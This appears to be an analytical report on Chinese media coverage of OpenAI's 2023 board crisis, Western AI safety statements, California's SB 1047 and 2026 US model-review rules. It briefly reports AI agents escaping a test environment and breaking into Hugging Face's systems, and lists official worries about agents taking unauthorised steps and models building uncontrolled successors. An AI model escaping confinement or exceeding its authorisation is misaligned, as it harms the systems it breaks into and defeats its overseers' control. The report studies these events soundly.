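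### The safety board episode

One of the memo's complaints about Altman's candour is also about safety oversight. OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board that reviewed new models before release. The memo accuses Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought about sending GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of the company's main model, through that review.

Murati gave her own account in a video deposition that the court saw in May 2026. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a model to skip the safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, Murati answered "no". A report by The Verge, copied on the site techyes, adds that she checked with Kwon and found that what he and Altman said "were not the same thing". To be safe, she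 made sure that the model went through the review. Sutskever had not known whether the model went through the review, or whether Altman was for or against it.

Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related" and said she had wanted him to lead clearly and not undermine her work. Supporters of the safety-versus-commercialization explanation can point out that the disputed statement would have let a product reach customers sooner by skipping a safety check. But the model went through the review, so the statement did not lead to an unsafe release.

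For the directors, though, such a false statement was a bigger problem than a disagreement about one model. They had to judge whether OpenAI was keeping to its mission, and the outside directors depended on its managers to tell them what the company was building and which checks it had done. If they could not believe the chief executive, they could not know whether the pace was safe, even if they had no objection to it in principle. This is how Lightcap, Shear and WilmerHale could all deny that the board had acted over safety while Toner included safety processes among the things Altman had misrepresented. Murati found out by asking Kwon, but an outside director who heard the same assurance from Altman would have had little reason to check it.

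## How 36Kr covered Western open letters and AI regulation

Searches found no 36Kr article on the open letters, Californian bill or American executive order that were meant to restrain AI companies between 2023 and 2026. It is therefore unknown whether the site presented them as caution, as rivalry between companies or as a threat to Chinese developers. 36Kr may still have covered them, because it publishes far too much for a failed search to rule that out.

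Other Chinese outlets wrote about the earliest proposal (the March 2023 letter) and the latest (the 2026 American rules). Nothing indicates that 36Kr republished their articles.

### Three public statements

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories wanted laboratories to spend the time agreeing on safety rules that outside experts would audit. If the laboratories did not stop quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They also called for public funding of safety research and for institutions that could cope with the economic and political disruption that AI would cause, "especially to democracy".

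安全牛 (Anquanniu), a Chinese cybersecurity outlet, reproduced the letter's English text in its article, including the phrase about democracy. Readers who knew English could therefore see the argument that AI posed a risk, as well as the news that famous people had signed. They could also read the argument that society had paused other potentially catastrophic technologies and could do the same with AI. This suggests that a Chinese site could publish the letter without cutting its political content, though English text on a specialist site is only weak evidence of what editors would allow.

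The article survives on another site, 安全内参 (Anquan Neican), with a note that the opinions are the author's own and that the site reprinted it to pass on information.

A much shorter statement followed two months after the letter. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) quotes its single sentence, in which the signatories asked the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not ask for a pause or a law. The press release's headline went further and put the risk itself "on Scale with Nuclear War". A person can think that a danger deserves the same attention as nuclear war without thinking it equally likely or equally bad, and a journalist who translated only the headline would have lost that distinction.

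Altman signed the one-sentence statement, along with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He did so less than six months before OpenAI's board dismissed him, which complicates the contrast that Chinese newspapers then drew between a businessman and a worried scientist. But the statement didn't commit anyone to do anything, so Altman gave up little by signing it.

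In the third and most demanding statement, in October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, which the *Statement on Superintelligence* describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". According to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably. The newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders. The statement's page later showed 71,390, including 5,000 who had signed the same petition through the campaign group Ekō.

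The pause proposed in 2023 could have ended after six months regardless of what the laboratories had learned. The ban proposed in 2025 has no end date and would lift only when two conditions were met. Its drafters did not say who would judge whether developers had met them, or which country's public had to agree. This matters to Chinese readers because a ban that only some countries observed would change which country's companies were ahead.

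### California's SB 1047

The California bill SB 1047 would have required developers to run safety tests on AI models that cost more than US$100 million to train, according to Brice (2024) in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*. Because there was no federal law on the subject, the bill would in practice have set a national standard, and the technology industry lobbied hard against it.

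Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the governor's message with comments. Newsom described the bill as requiring developers and the companies supplying their computing power to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, with a new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, overseeing the work. Mowshowitz thought this made the bill sound more burdensome than it was. He read it as mostly requiring a developer to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it.

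Newsom objected that a rule for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That is a reasonable objection to using cost as the threshold, but a less convincing reason to have no rule at all, since large models are no safer if small ones are also dangerous.

Our search found no Chinese article on SB 1047, from 36Kr or any other outlet. Coverage of this bill would have been the most revealing, because a Chinese business site could have presented its defeat either as industry killing a safety measure or as a lucky escape for American companies, and the facts would have supported both accounts.

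### The 2026 American access framework

The federal government had opposed most AI regulation until President Donald Trump's order of 2 June 2026, which asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*).

Two Chinese business outlets covered what followed in detail. 高 (2026), in *从自由放任到提前审查，美国政府对AI监管态度缘何U型转变？*, wrote for Yicai (第一财经) on 3 July. The headline asks why Washington had made a "U-shaped" turn from leaving AI alone to reviewing it in advance. The answer in the article is mostly about people. Citing media reports, 高 (Gao Ya) described three camps in the administration:

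- Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, feared that foreign adversaries would turn the most advanced models into weapons, and wanted tighter limits.
- David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, wanted companies to innovate and race freely.
- Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, preferred a middle course in which companies volunteered an early look.

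An earlier draft gave the government 90 days. The White House cancelled a 21 May signing ceremony that morning, reportedly after Trump spoke by phone to Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The version Trump signed in June was almost identical except for the shorter period. Sacks called the change a "game changer" because a laboratory could go through the government's review during its usual preparations, avoiding a delay.

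高 tells a story of factions and last-minute telephone calls, much like the Chinese accounts of OpenAI's boardroom but without the court imagery. 高 explains well why the number went from 90 to 30, but much less well why an administration that disliked regulation wanted to see the models at all, and quotes no safety researcher who might have explained it. The only expert 高 interviewed, Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum, said in general terms that well-designed regulation can encourage innovation.

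虎嗅网's *GPT-5.6与Mythos5，第一代白宫“许可”的模型* (2026) is more interested in the models. 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), a technology and business site with a similar readership to 36Kr's, published it on 27 June. The article sets out five things that worried American officials:

- Models could find software flaws and help to exploit them, which is useful to attackers and defenders alike.
- They could make dangerous biological or chemical work easier for people without training.
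- Teams of AI agents working for hours or days could misread their instructions or take steps that nobody had authorised.
- A model that greatly sped up AI research could become a means of producing successors that people did not control.
- Foreign militaries and intelligence services could use American models.

The fourth worry is close to the one behind OpenAI's superalignment project, which Chinese writers in 2023 had to explain through Sutskever's beliefs. By 2026 it could appear in a list of government concerns, alongside OpenAI's own assessment that its new GPT-5.6 models had reached its "high" threshold for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, but not for self-improvement.

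虎嗅网 considered the new arrangement licensing in all but name, while 高 called it voluntary review and noted that the order expressly rules out compulsory licences. Events in June supported 虎嗅网's view of how the arrangement works in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers against Anthropic, which had to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline. At the end of the month OpenAI, at the government's request, released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of "trusted partners", whom officials approved one at a time. A company that had just seen a rival's models taken offline would think carefully before declining a voluntary review. But the government stopped Anthropic with export controls, a separate and older power, so the case does not show that the June order itself amounts to a licence.

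The articles also give different reasons for the action against Anthropic. 高 reported that officials had cited "jailbreaks", ways around a model's safeguards that people could exploit for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic settled by agreeing to block more requests and pass them to an older, weaker model. 虎嗅网 gave fear of foreign armies and spies as the core reason, and noted that the restrictions applied even to foreign employees inside the United States. These reasons are compatible, since a jailbreak matters more if a hostile government might use it.

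Neither outlet treats the measures mainly as a blow to China. 高 does not mention Chinese companies or Chinese AI rules, although a ban on foreign users would have covered users in China. 虎嗅网 stresses the costs to American firms, which spend enormous sums on training and earn much of it back soon after release, so an unpredictable delay is expensive. It also warns that if only a few approved organisations can use the strongest models, everyone else will be less able to defend themselves. As a remedy, it reports a proposal by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, to turn companies' existing safety frameworks into federal requirements, with government-certified auditors to check them and some liability protection for companies that pass. The proposal is much like SB 1047 as Mowshowitz read it, with the auditors added.

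The article observes that abilities only the best models have today may appear within months in smaller, cheaper models that anyone can download. If so, holding back a particular American model does little more than briefly delay the spread of its abilities.

### American AI risk in Chinese discussion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. ChinaTalk, an English-language newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, surveyed the Chinese reaction after investigators published their findings in late August. The survey covers state media, social media and security experts, and does not mention 36Kr.

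Much of the reaction was patriotic. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to analyse the attack because the safeguards on commercial models blocked the data it needed. The state news agency Xinhua wrote that the Chinese model had "saved the day", and state-led accounts on Weibo promoted hashtags about OpenAI losing control. 安全内参, the site that had reprinted the 2023 letter with a disclaimer, concluded that Chinese models were better than American ones at cyber defence. There is little evidence that the model saved the day. A Hugging Face manager did say that it had helped to contain the attack quickly, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel read both investigators' reports and found no evidence that open models helped significantly during the attack. ChinaTalk does not assume that Beijing ordered the patriotic line, since Chinese media know that nationalism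 attracts an audience.

The security experts were more worried. Zhou Hongyi, co-founder of the security company Qihoo 360, rejected the idea that the main lesson was Chinese models beating American ones. He was alarmed that an agent can keep trying after thousands of failures, which makes attacks cheap. He argued that companies need firm limits on what their agents can reach and a way to shut them off at once. Huang Wenhong, of a research institute under China's industry ministry, wanted organisations to treat every agent as a potential insider threat. Zhou and Huang assumed that the technical danger would reach China too, whereas the experts Global Times interviewed in 2023 had explained why an OpenAI-style revolt was unlikely there.

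Their advice is in tension with the official enthusiasm for open models. Zhou wanted companies in critical fields such as finance and healthcare to have models they could run on their own machines, so that sensitive data stayed in-house and nobody else set a model's permissions and rules. An attacker would have the same freedom. ChinaTalk expects Chinese policy to keep favouring openness unless a sudden incident changes it.

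The most political response came on 30 August from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary channel of the state broadcaster CCTV that observers regard as close to official thinking. It attacked Anthropic, which had no part in the July break-in, and accused its chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a saviour complex drawn from effective altruism. The agency article in China Daily had linked OpenAI's directors to the same movement in 2023. Yuyuan Tantian claims that people with such beliefs now serve Washington in an AI arms race, and calls this the "American disease" (美国病).

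That is hard to reconcile with what 高 and 虎嗅网 had told Chinese business readers two months earlier, that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. 虎嗅网 traced the dispute to the company's refusal to support fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. A company can share a government's aims and still fight with it over terms, but "tool" is a strong word for a company that the government had just forced to withdraw its best models.

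Yuyuan Tantian's other argument, about who defines safety, deserves more attention. Its commentator wrote that Washington calls Chinese models a safety threat because they are cheaper and more open, and that if an American company writes the definition of safety, its competitors will always be judged unsafe. The commentator asked for a scientific definition that both countries could accept. The Chinese word, 安全, means both "safety" and "security", and translators of this passage disagreed over which to use. Agreeing on what the word covers would have to come before the agreement that the signatories of the 2025 statement wanted, which was scientific agreement that superintelligence was safe before anyone built it.
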